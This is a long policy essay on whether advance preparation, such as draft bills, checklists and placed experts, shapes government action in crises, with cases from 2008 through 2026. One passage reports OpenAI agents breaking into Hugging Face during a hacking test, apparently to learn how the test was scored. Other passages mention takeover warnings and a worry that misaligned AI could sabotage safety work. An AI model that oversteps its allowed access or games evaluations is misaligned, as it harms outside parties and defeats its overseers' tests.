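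Swagel also describes preparation based on a wrong forecast. In December 2007 the Treasury and the mortgage industry agreed on a fast procedure for changing home loans because they expected scheduled interest rate increases to cause foreclosures. Those increases turned out not to be the main cause. Swagel still credits the procedure with laying the groundwork for a widely praised programme at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. He was defending his own department's record, and that agency had its own experience to draw on, but a procedure for changing loans is useful whatever the reason borrowers fall behind.

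### Eighty-two recommendations

The second example is better documented. In 2019 Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published 82 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had entered American government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents.

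*2022 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2022) lists a national incident-reporting law as recommendation 5.2.2 and marks it fully implemented. According to Ma and Montgomery, the government had spent years encouraging companies to report attacks voluntarily, and attitudes to a compulsory rule shifted as major incidents piled up in 2020 and 2021. That shift is close to what Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

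Alternatively, the resemblance between the 2022 law and the Commission's recommendation could partly reflect an older practice that both extended. *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P'ng, 2025) traces federal reporting duties for private companies back to a 2013 rule for defence contractors. By September 2023, 22 federal agencies administered 45 such requirements between them. The 2013 rule gave contractors 72 hours to report an incident, the same limit as in the 2022 law.

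Ma and Montgomery count any government action that agrees with a recommendation as progress, whoever caused it. They also say that even bills based on the Commission's own templates never came out exactly as it had imagined. Their scores therefore measure agreement between the Commission's recommendations and later policy, which is an upper limit on the Commission's influence.

The essay also says that the government carried out roughly 80% of the recommendations within five years. However, the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* from CSC 2.0, the Commission's successor project, puts the fully implemented share at about 35%, with another 34% nearing implementation and 17% on track. The total reaches 80% only if it includes most of the recommendations that are merely on track. According to MeriTalk, the fully implemented share had been 48% a year earlier, so the government had undone or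 neglected some of what it had finished.

Even the reporting law has yet to produce a compulsory report, because its duties depend on a rule from the federal cybersecurity agency that is not yet in effect. Poireault's news feature *US* (2026) reports that the agency missed a deadline in October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026. The rule went to its final review by 1 October 2026 and will probably take effect early in 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). If so, companies will start reporting about six years after the hack became public. The law easily passes the test of adoption, but someone preparing for a crunch period of a few months should count it as a failure.

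### The PATRIOT Act

The essay's third example, given without a source, is that surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the "backbone" of the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The dates fit, since the Justice Department had a draft before Congress in little more than a week and President George W. Bush signed the Act 45 days after the attacks. Some of the content also predated the attacks. In 2000, for example, the Clinton administration proposed extending the rules for recording dialled phone numbers to internet traffic, and the Act did so.

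A few such provisions don't show that the core of the Act was drafted in advance. To establish that, someone would have to date the earliest draft of each section. If it was, that is also a warning, because the drafts that are ready in an emergency are the ones agencies already wanted, whether or not they would have prevented the attack.

### Chatham House's three crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report of March 2026, makes a related argument about international agreements. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think US-China rivalry makes binding agreement on advanced AI close to impossible for now. They think a crisis could change that, so they recommend preparing treaty texts, testing bodies and emergency contacts in advance. Their evidence comes from desk research and expert interviews on three crises.

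They regard the response to the 2008 financial crisis as the success. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and had experts, all the large economies were suffering at once, and people broadly agreed on what had gone wrong. Governments later set up the Financial Stability Board and tightened bank capital rules.

In May 2017, the malicious software WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but had technical credibility, and it coordinated with private companies through informal contacts. However, nobody had planned the step that stopped the spread, which was an independent researcher buying a domain name.

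The response to COVID-19 is an example of failure. The World Health Organization existed but could not enforce anything, governments competed for vaccines, and people disputed the origin of the virus and the advice of experts.

They include a failure and chose the cases partly for their different kinds of response, which helps. But they explain three crises with four conditions (shared harm, institutions already in place, agreement on the facts, and concentrated authority), so they have Lijphart's problem of too few cases. It is also hard to say in advance whether a condition holds. The World Health Organization was already in place, for example, and they count it as too weak only after seeing how it did.

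The WannaCry case is weaker than their summary suggests. They credit the attack with helping to clarify which targets are off limits to states in cyberspace, but mention in a note that a United Nations group had been developing those norms since 2015. They also say the attack led to very little international governance because no institution had the authority or the mechanisms ready. That may be true, but one person stopped the attack by evening, so governments had little reason to negotiate a treaty.

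Wilkinson and colleagues' best example of a prepared text involved no sudden crisis. An American-led draft for phasing out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The researchers think having the draft ready made agreement faster. It seems to have helped once governments were willing to agree, which took years.

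### Plans that a crisis left unused

The essay's three examples all end with a new law. They may show how Congress writes a law after it has decided to act, but they can't show how often a crisis leads anyone to use a prepared plan. That requires counting the plans that nobody used, several of which come from the same crises as the three examples.

On 31 March 2008, the Treasury published a long-planned blueprint for reorganising financial regulation. When the crisis peaked six months later, Swagel recalls, everyone agreed that this was the wrong time for fundamental changes. Officials used the blueprint only to check that their emergency measures did not conflict with it.

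The Solarium list contains more examples. Of its 82 recommendations, the government had fully implemented 25 by September 2022, two and a half years after publication. Ten had made limited progress, and two faced what Ma and Montgomery call significant barriers. Those two were proposals to create cybersecurity committees in the House and Senate and to pass a national law on data security and privacy, and both came with draft legislation. Ma and Montgomery describe proposals in this category as "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action", but Congress took up neither after SolarWinds, which was already a fairly serious cyber crisis.

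One pair of recommendations comes close to a fair comparison. The Commission proposed the incident-reporting law together with a national law requiring companies to tell people when their data has been lost. It expected strong resistance to both, and the same run of attacks made both more feasible. Congress passed only the incident-reporting law, and the amount of preparation doesn't explain the difference. All 50 states already had notification laws, as P'ng notes, so a national one would have filled less of a gap and probably set off more of a fight over whether state or federal rules would prevail.

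A third case shows how a draft can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. The Commission wanted a shared system for information about cyber threats, and the House included it in its version of the 2022 defence bill, but the final bill left it out. Ma and Montgomery explain that proposals like this fall under the jurisdiction of many committees, and that the chair and senior opposition member of each must agree before the proposal can go into the defence bill. Drafting a proposal in advance does not remove those vetoes.

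The best-known examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Obama administration left behind a 69-page playbook for outbreaks, which the Trump administration did not follow in early 2020. Britain had a pandemic strategy from 2011, written mainly for influenza, and its official COVID-19 inquiry found in 2024 that the government had virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as the virus arrived. People preparing for an AI crisis can't be sure of avoiding bad plans or bad leaders who ignore them, even if a defender of preparation could blame those for what happened in the pandemic.

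The other cases add evidence for one part of the inference from 2023, that governments wanting to act quickly tend to use options that someone close to them has already worked out. They don't add evidence that preparing a plan makes its adoption likely. In the one case with a full list of recommendations, fewer than a third were fully in place after two and a half years, even though Congress had created the Commission and sitting members of Congress served on it. The rate for outside advocates is probably lower.

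### A second surge

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Leicht had expected roughly this kind of medium-sized harm to raise the alarm with or without advocates, so the renewed attention is poor evidence that anyone's earlier campaigning worked. The responses are more useful evidence, because one can check which of them relied on something that already existed.

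METR is the clearest case. It began as the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which started work before ChatGPT came out. Redwood Research, which also published a report on the attack in August, was founded in 2021. Both had staff who had studied misbehaving AI systems for years, and both published their reports within about six weeks of the attack. A security company could have examined the break-in just as fast, but it would have had less experience in working out why the agents did it.

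On 9 September OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). In it Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress for compulsory national safety rules and pointed to a blueprint OpenAI already had. He also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. The bills covered independent assessors of AI risk, standards for AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

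Lehane admits that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. This is how Kingdon's policy windows are supposed to work. California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so all four were probably under way before July, although legislators can rewrite a bill later. Without such bills, OpenAI would have had nothing to endorse in September.

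Other parts of the statement look improvised. OpenAI wants companies to notify any organisation whose security their models have broken through, which fits the July attack fairly closely. It was still working out which other incidents companies should have to report to the federal government. Incident reporting was an old idea by then, but even a company with a large policy staff had not worked out the details a law would need.

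Lehane's job is to influence policy for OpenAI, whose agents had just attacked Hugging Face, a company his statement never mentions. OpenAI may prefer helping to write national rules now to facing harsher ones later. By claiming that the window is open, Lehane is also pressing Congress to act. The federal response at the end of September was the voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

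| Response in 2026 | What existed before July | What seems to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigations | METR and Redwood Research, with experienced staff | Studying a real attack by AI agents |
| OpenAI's request for a federal law | Its own blueprint | Asking Congress to act before it adjourned |
| OpenAI's support for state rules | SB 53, the RAISE Act and probably all four California bills | Support for bills it had not endorsed before |
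| Notice to organisations that a model has broken into | General proposals for incident reporting | The specific duty |
| White House accord | The voluntary commitments of 2023 | An outside auditor and a board committee |

Most of the middle column dates from 2023 to early 2026. SB 1047 failed in the first surge but led to preparation for the second, because Newsom sought advice after vetoing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) provided that advice 13 months before the attack. It recommended independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Its reviewers included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Helen Toner of CSET. It also mentions bills in Illinois and New York that would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits.

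This is encouraging for people whose proposals failed in 2023 and 2024, but it makes 2026 a poor second test of early groundwork. People did much of this preparation when AI was already a prominent political subject and legislators were asking for drafts. A donor who paid for AI policy work in 2018 had neither advantage. The two surges also involved many of the same people, companies and institutions, so they aren't independent cases.

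### The "February 2020" memo

Early in 2026, someone who works on AI policy wrote a memo urging colleagues to prepare for AI to suddenly become the most important political issue. The memo calls this a "February 2020" moment, because COVID-19 was about to do the same that month. It recommends that every AI organisation choose the one to three crises it thinks most likely, write a detailed list of tasks for each and update the lists twice a year. It also suggests using each list to work out what the organisation would wish it had already done, such as getting to know the staff of a particular committee.

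The memo went online after the attack on Hugging Face. Its author says some people had found planning based on it very helpful in responding to that incident, which was smaller than the crisis the memo describes.

That evidence is second-hand. The author doesn't name these people or say how many there were, what they did differently, or whether any official acted differently as a result. People who found a memo useful are also more likely to tell its author than people who forgot about it. Most readers who liked the memo would probably call it helpful even if it had changed nothing outside their own offices, so the remark is very weak evidence about whether checklists affect policy.

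The memo has one advantage over the recollections of 2023, because it existed before the attack. If the people who used it kept dated copies of their lists, a researcher could compare those lists with what they did in July and August, and with what similar organisations without lists did. The memo's author also admits to not having a finished plan and warns that an organisation that declares a crisis too early could damage everyone else's credibility.

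One reader objected that 2026 was not a real opening, since the government had done nothing on the scale of its response to Pearl Harbor. The reader added that the New Deal came about three and a half years after the 1929 crash. Lehane, by contrast, had declared the window open within two months of the attack. If people can decide afterwards whether a crisis counted as an opening, they can excuse any unused plan by saying that the crisis didn't count.

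### A test fixed in advance

The Solarium list shows that a better record is possible. It is dated and numbered, and staff scored each item every year on a published scale. It lacks predictions made in advance, scorers who had no part in writing the plans, and a comparison group of similar but less thoroughly prepared proposals.

People preparing for the next AI surge could add these now by depositing each plan with an archive that records the date. Plans that would lose their value if published could stay sealed until after the crisis. Here is an invented example of an entry.

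| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan | Draft duty to report break-ins by AI systems, deposited on 1 March 2027 |
| Crisis that would count | An AI system causes at least $100 million of damage to outsiders |
| Distinctive feature | Reports go to two named agencies, with an unusual definition of a break-in |
| Prediction | 15% chance that a federal law or order contains the duty within a year of the crisis |
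| Later check | Whether the duty is in force three years after adoption |
| Comparison | A proposal on a similar subject that got only a one-page summary |

The distinctive feature lets a researcher tell whether policymakers used a proposal or matched it by coincidence, as the choice of the Defense Production Act did for the reporting rule in Biden's order. The definition of a crisis matters just as much, because the researcher then has to count every crisis that meets it, including those that led to no action, which most histories omit.

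The comparison group is the hardest part. If a funder develops the ideas it finds most promising, they may do better just because they were more promising. The funder could instead draw lots among ideas it considers about equally good, as the Texas senators did. The ideas drawn would each get a full draft, a tested method and someone to explain them to officials, while the rest would get a page each. No funder can afford to develop every good idea, so a lottery among the borderline ones need not waste much.

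Small numbers would still be a problem. Suppose a funder picks 20 of 40 ideas at random to develop, and governments adopt 6 of those 20 and 2 of the rest. Preparation would appear to triple the chance of adoption, but a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 12% of the time even if preparation had no effect. If the true adoption rates were 30% and 10%, a study would need about 62 ideas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That calculation also assumes that each idea is decided on separately, and the clauses of Biden's order were not.

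Several funders could pool their lists to reach such numbers, though ideas would spread between the groups as people talked. A smaller register without a lottery would still be useful, because it would record the number of plans before anyone knew which had succeeded and show whether the people who prepare them can predict which ones governments will use. The Commission expected strong resistance to compulsory incident reporting, but it became one of the Commission's clearest successes.

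## What planners for a later crunch period can take from 2023

A register like that would have to cover several crises before anyone could learn much from it, but people preparing for the crunch period have to spend their money before then.

In 2021, some people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, were planning for what they called "final crunch time". They expected much of the important research to happen then, because researchers would finally have powerful systems to experiment on. The task in 2021 was to prepare whoever would do that research, who would need access to the leading companies' models, knowledge of fields that nobody would have time to study later, and practice in picking up new AI tools quickly. Someone suggested fire drills, in which an organisation spends a day pretending that a company has just announced a breakthrough.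 Another person pointed out that nobody had settled who would declare the crunch or on what evidence, and feared that people would spend much of the crunch arguing about it.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, gave a fuller account in October 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. She said the crunch begins when AI systems do nearly all the work of developing better AI. By default, superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that people could no longer control it, might then be 12 months away. She would redirect as much AI labour as possible from building the next models to protecting people from them. AI systems would work on alignment, repair software flaws before attackers found them, develop defences against new diseases and help governments negotiate. She would much rather the transition took ten years than one,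 but thinks the same work would be needed either way.

Her plan depends on AI becoming very useful at least six months before it becomes uncontrollable, and on somebody noticing that gap. It also fails if the first such systems are brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else. But she thinks it would most likely fail because the companies never redirect their AI labour. A company whose AI systems could do the work of 100,000 very able people might assign the equivalent of 100 of them to safety. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI aims to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, but he did not say what share of its AI labour would go to this.

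Cotra recommends using the years before the crunch for work that AI systems will be least able to do during the crunch, which is mostly work with long lead times, such as stockpiling protective equipment. Public acceptance of an idea can also take years, so someone has to start explaining now why the United States and China might agree to slow AI down. She also wants governments to adopt AI faster, because otherwise regulators will be much slower than the companies they oversee.

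### Five differences from the surge

| | The 2023 surge | The crunch period as planners imagine it | Does the 2023 evidence carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A product anyone could try | Faster AI research inside companies, or an accident | Only if the trigger is public |
| Time available | About two years | Perhaps six to twelve months | To quick measures, but not to most laws |
| Who holds the information | The public could see much of it | Mostly the companies | Poorly |
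| Can AI do the preparing? | Hardly | Some of it, perhaps most | Poorly for drafting, better for trust and consensus |
| Can people undo mistakes? | Mostly | Perhaps not | Hardly at all |

The first sign of a later crunch may be a disputed number, which is unlikely to move a legislature the way ChatGPT did, because people needed no explanation to understand a chatbot that writes essays. For example, METR, the testing non-profit, studied AI research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Some people in AI safety said the finding made them feel physically ill. Sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster, which could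 explain the improvement.

Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes the renewed alarm of September 2026 to a series of incidents and researchers' warnings. A break-in by AI agents is a public event, so a crunch that began with one would resemble 2023 more closely than a crunch that began quietly. The 2023 evidence that governments respond to sudden attention therefore applies to a crunch with a visible accident near its start, but hardly at all to one without such an accident.

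Biden signed his executive order 334 days after ChatGPT's release. In a 12-month crunch, the same delay would leave federal agencies one month to carry out the order. The EU's AI Act entered into force after 20 months, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later. In a six-month crunch, the White House commitments would also have come too late, but the tests of GPT-4 and Italy's block on ChatGPT would have been in time. The evidence about tests, public statements and existing legal powers applies better to a later crunch than the evidence about new laws.

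In 2023 officials could try OpenAI's product themselves and see roughly what it could do, even though they didn't know how OpenAI had trained it. In a crunch, companies may never release the systems that matter most. Cotra points out that companies publish test results when they release a model, which reveals little if they have a much stronger one in use internally. She wants them to report their best internal scores every three months, along with the share of code that AI systems both write and review. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, and Anthropic removed a good deal of data from METR's public report. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, describes even a partial view of the companies' work on self-improving AI as rare.

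House Democratic committee leaders have now asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. But there is no example from 2023 of a government learning about a dangerous model that a company wanted to keep quiet, so we can't tell from that year whether preparation helps governments find out.

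People did the groundwork for 2023 by hand. If an official in the crunch can get ten versions of a reporting law from an AI system in a morning, having a draft ready will be less useful than it was in 2023. The official will still need to know which version to trust, and companies and legislators will still need to accept it. Cotra expects AI to be better at tasks where success is quick to check, such as programming, than at policy design or running a project for a year. She also worries that a misaligned system would deliberately do protective work badly. So AI may take over the drafting while people remain responsible for checking it, and 2023 provides little evidence of how well they would do that.

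The last difference, that policies could still be revised after 2023, matters most. Trump revoked Biden's order, and California replaced a failed bill with a lighter one. People could argue about whether these changes were improvements because nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime. Getting something adopted and improving it later worked well during the surge. If a company loses control of a superintelligent system, there may be no chance to correct a plan afterward, and a bad plan adopted quickly could be worse than none.

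### Ready drafts and the wrong kind of incident

Rohin Shah's wish to have larger requests ready for governments suggests the most obvious lesson of 2023, which is to keep drafts ready. The events of 2026 support this lesson, with a qualification.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would require companies to report incidents within 15 days. But as introduced, it covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. On a plain reading, the bill would not have covered the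 attack that prompted it, because that attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

The bill's sponsors may have had most of the text ready but imagined a different accident, or they may have written it in a hurry. Either way, the bill came quickly but did not fit the accident well, and it was still in committee in late November. A draft for the crunch period should probably consist of separate clauses, so that a legislator can quickly replace the definition of an incident, for example, without rewriting the penalties.

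Drafts also have to suit what politicians want. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (January 2026) predicted a short opening for federal law after that November's midterm elections and advised people to prepare for it. He expected legislators to bring their own priorities, such as children's safety and jobs, and thought they would drop a separate proposal on advanced AI during bargaining. He therefore recommended finding the best version of what legislators already wanted. A law on children and chatbots, for example, could require tests for deception and flattery instead of age checks, and the same tests would be useful for more powerful models.

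An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* said legislators would enter 2027 feeling that they had to act but not knowing what to ask for. That is a reason to have drafts on several subjects. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* recommends preparing mainly for an AI disaster and secondarily for mass unemployment. The two would call for quite different laws. The checklist memo of early 2026 also allows for several crises.

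### People who can decide quickly

Cotra's experience is some evidence for placing people early. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them. Cotra had never made a grant in her six years at Open Philanthropy, but she then made about 50 in roughly six weeks. Because she already knew the research and the organisation, she could switch to grantmaking almost overnight, which a new employee could hardly have done.

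She was not satisfied with the results, because she had no time to examine any project properly. She also doubts that Open Philanthropy could spend a billion dollars quickly in a crunch. Grants there usually start with a junior staff member and pass through two to four layers of approval, and nobody would want that process for such a large decision. An organisation preparing for the crunch therefore needs people who know the subject and an advance agreement on how much each of them may spend or promise without asking. The agreement costs much less, but people rarely mention it when they describe the successes of 2023.

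People placed in government also leave. Paul Christiano left the American institute in 2026, though he still advises it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which he warns that AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If he is right, he left shortly before his work there would have mattered most. Donors who fund fellowships now can't choose who will be in office when the crunch begins, though former officials keep some of their contacts.

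The access that experts had in 2023 may not return either. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians in 2023 wanted knowledgeable people to explain a new technology, but now have opinions about it and treat outside advice as ordinary lobbying. Planners who judge from 2023 will probably overestimate what an unknown expert can achieve by arriving in Washington after a crisis starts. People whom officials already trust should lose less from this change, which is a reason to place people early.

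### Leicht's case for institutions first

Leicht also argued in his 2024 tally of outcomes that an early push for binding law can do lasting damage. Public attention arrived in 2022, before models could cause most of the harms that advocates feared. To win support for strict rules, advocates had to describe those harms vividly, and politicians remembered the descriptions better than the caveats. Some came to believe that AI-assisted pandemics were much closer than the evidence supported. When later studies found that the models of the time were only of limited help in causing a pandemic, the people who had relied on that example lost credibility.

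Rules about future dangers also burden companies before they bring any benefit. Companies have to file reports immediately, while the disaster the rules are meant to prevent may be years away. Advocates also take on their allies' enemies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, for example, so opponents could portray the bill as an attempt by people with threatened jobs to hold AI back. Leicht expected the opponents to return faster and better organised because they now knew each other and had learned which attacks worked.

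He thought testing institutes avoided most of this. Few companies object to a new body that measures things, and its staff can gain expertise and a reputation before anyone asks them to enforce a rule. When the risks become concrete, a recommendation from an established government body will have influence. He would have spent more of the first policy window funding these institutes and writing them into law.

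Opposition to AI regulation did last. At the Paris summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety". By January 2026, opponents had a political fund called Leading the Future, and the White House was trying to override state laws. But Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* lists several possible reasons for governments' loss of interest in AI safety, including changes of government and a stronger sense of competition. Companies with billions at stake would presumably have organised against binding rules whenever somebody proposed them. Leicht's claim that the early push created the opposition therefore also depends on an uncertain counterfactual.

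There is also less evidence of lost credibility than one would expect. In 2023 some people worried that by 2028 the warnings would look silly and nobody would listen to new ones, but the midterm elections of November 2026 suggest otherwise. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. Many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity prices. Ted Cruz, who in 2024 attacked RAND's part in Biden's order, now hopes for common ground between the parties on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. One sentence from one senator is only slight evidence that the cause was not permanently damaged.

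The advice on institutions holds up better, though the British case supports it more than the American one. It needs amending for a crunch, because an institute that examines models by agreement sees only what companies choose to show it, and in a crunch they may have strong reasons to withhold their best models. Cotra also doubts that a government office with 10 or even 50 staff could interpret the evidence fast enough and persuade everyone else to act on it. She would prefer companies to publish the information, so that independent scientists, including well-known sceptics, could look at it and change their minds in public. A legal duty to disclose internal progress is therefore worth seeking early, even if one accepts Leicht's argument about other binding rules. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both emphasise transparency, are steps in that direction.

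### If there is no later chance

Leicht acknowledges that his advice to save political capital makes sense only if there will be another chance to use it. He wrote that if 2023 was the only opportunity, advocates should if anything have gone "more all in". His argument assumes that AI becomes dangerous fairly smoothly, with warnings along the way, and he admits that it is less persuasive if progress comes in sudden jumps.

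Many people now think time is very short. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Christiano thinks that building AI as fast and easily as possible would carry roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover. He would probably slow down now to gain time to develop the security and governance that would let people stop later. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* argues that catastrophe may be only a few years away and that advocates should use a brief window of attention in 2026 to redirect politicians' worries. Its author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of work, warns readers to discount the argument accordingly. Lehane wrote that the greater risk is waiting too long, though OpenAI has its own reasons to want a federal law soon.

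In 2026, incidents opened a second window before any catastrophe, which supports Leicht on one point. But if Christiano's forecast is right, this window may be the last, and saving capital for a third would be a mistake. The two sides mostly disagree about how much time remains, which we can't learn from the 2023 surge.

The second window also shows how short windows can be. Lehane declared it open on 9 September 2026. A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. The window may reopen when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but Leicht expected it to close again once the presidential primary campaigns begin, around the end of that year. Even while it is open, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats have 56, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

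Political capital may not work like savings. *Slowing AI*, a short post about how the crunch will differ from earlier years, claims that gaining time now mostly doesn't reduce the time that can be gained later. A policy that slows dangerous AI today would make similar policies more likely in future. The important exception is a company's lead over its rivals. If the leading company slows down alone, the others catch up, and it can't use the same lead again in the crunch. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. If the companies slowed together, the leading company wouldn't have to give up its lead.

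So 2023 gives little support to the advice to save political capital, though that advice may still be right for a particular request. An advocate who wrongly predicts a specific disaster by a specific date will have a harder time getting the next meeting. But an advocate can avoid that mistake by stating the uncertainty, and need not keep quiet until the evidence is overwhelming. Thezvi's test seems more useful than a general rule about timing. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the decisive events come later.

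### A plan that costs one unit

An invented example shows how a planner might decide on such weak evidence. Suppose a plan takes 1 unit of money and effort, has a 10% chance of fitting the crisis that comes, and gains 30 units if it changes what governments do. Let d be the share of the crises it fits in which it changes what they do. In the rest, governments would have done the same thing anyway or they ignore the plan.

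expected gain = 0.10 × d × 30 = 3d

The plan is worth making if 3d is greater than 1, so preparation has to make the difference in more than a third of the crises it fits. For any other plan, the break-even point is:

break-even d = cost ÷ (chance of fitting × gain)

| Invented plan | Cost | Chance of fitting | Gain | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original plan | 1 | 10% | 30 | 33% |
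| Fits half as many crises | 1 | 5% | 30 | 67% |
| Much smaller gain | 1 | 10% | 9 | Never worth it |
| Cheaper | 0.2 | 10% | 30 | 7% |
| Suits many crises | 1 | 50% | 30 | 7% |
| Cheap and suits many crises | 0.2 | 50% | 30 | About 1% |
| Suits many crises but gains little | 1 | 50% | 6 | 33% |

The evidence from 2023 bears mainly on d. Suppose an optimist concludes from it that d is 50% and a sceptic concludes that d is 10%. The optimist expects to gain 0.5 units after costs from the original plan and the sceptic expects to lose 0.7, so they disagree about whether to make it. The optimist expects to gain 7.3 units from the cheap plan that suits many crises and the sceptic expects to gain 1.3, so both can go ahead with that plan even if they still disagree about 2023.

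We can also calculate the value of settling this disagreement. A donor who finds the optimist and the sceptic equally believable should use the average value of d, 30%, and decline the original plan, which would lose 0.1 units. If perfect research on 2023 revealed the true value, the donor would fund the plan only if d were 50%, which has an even chance, and would then gain 0.5 units. The research is therefore worth 0.25 units on average, a quarter of the cost of the plan. For the cheap plan, the research is worth nothing, because the donor would go ahead whatever it found. To reject that plan, someone would have to believe that preparation makes the difference in about one crisis in a hundred or fewer, which is hard to believe given the spread of the self-copying tests.

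A plan can also do harm, as Leicht warned. If the original plan has a 5% chance of causing a backlash that does 10 units of harm, its expected downside rises to 1.5 units and its break-even point rises to 50%. The same risk raises the smaller plan's break-even point to only about 5%. The risk is probably lower for the smaller plan, though, because a list of whom to call provokes less opposition than a bill.

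The sixth row of the table is harder to fill than it looks, because plans that suit many crises are often expensive or vague. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* tested policies against several possible AI futures and put a unified European capital market first among its urgent actions. Such a market might well help in most of those futures, but the EU has been working on one since 2015. Better candidates are a one-day emergency drill, an agreement on who may spend money in an emergency, and a model clause requiring companies to notify anyone whose systems their AI has broken into. None of these would prevent a catastrophe by itself, so their gains may be nearer 6 units than 30. At a cost of 0.2 units and a 50% chance of fitting the crisis, they would still be worth preparing if preparation made the difference in at least one crisis in 15.
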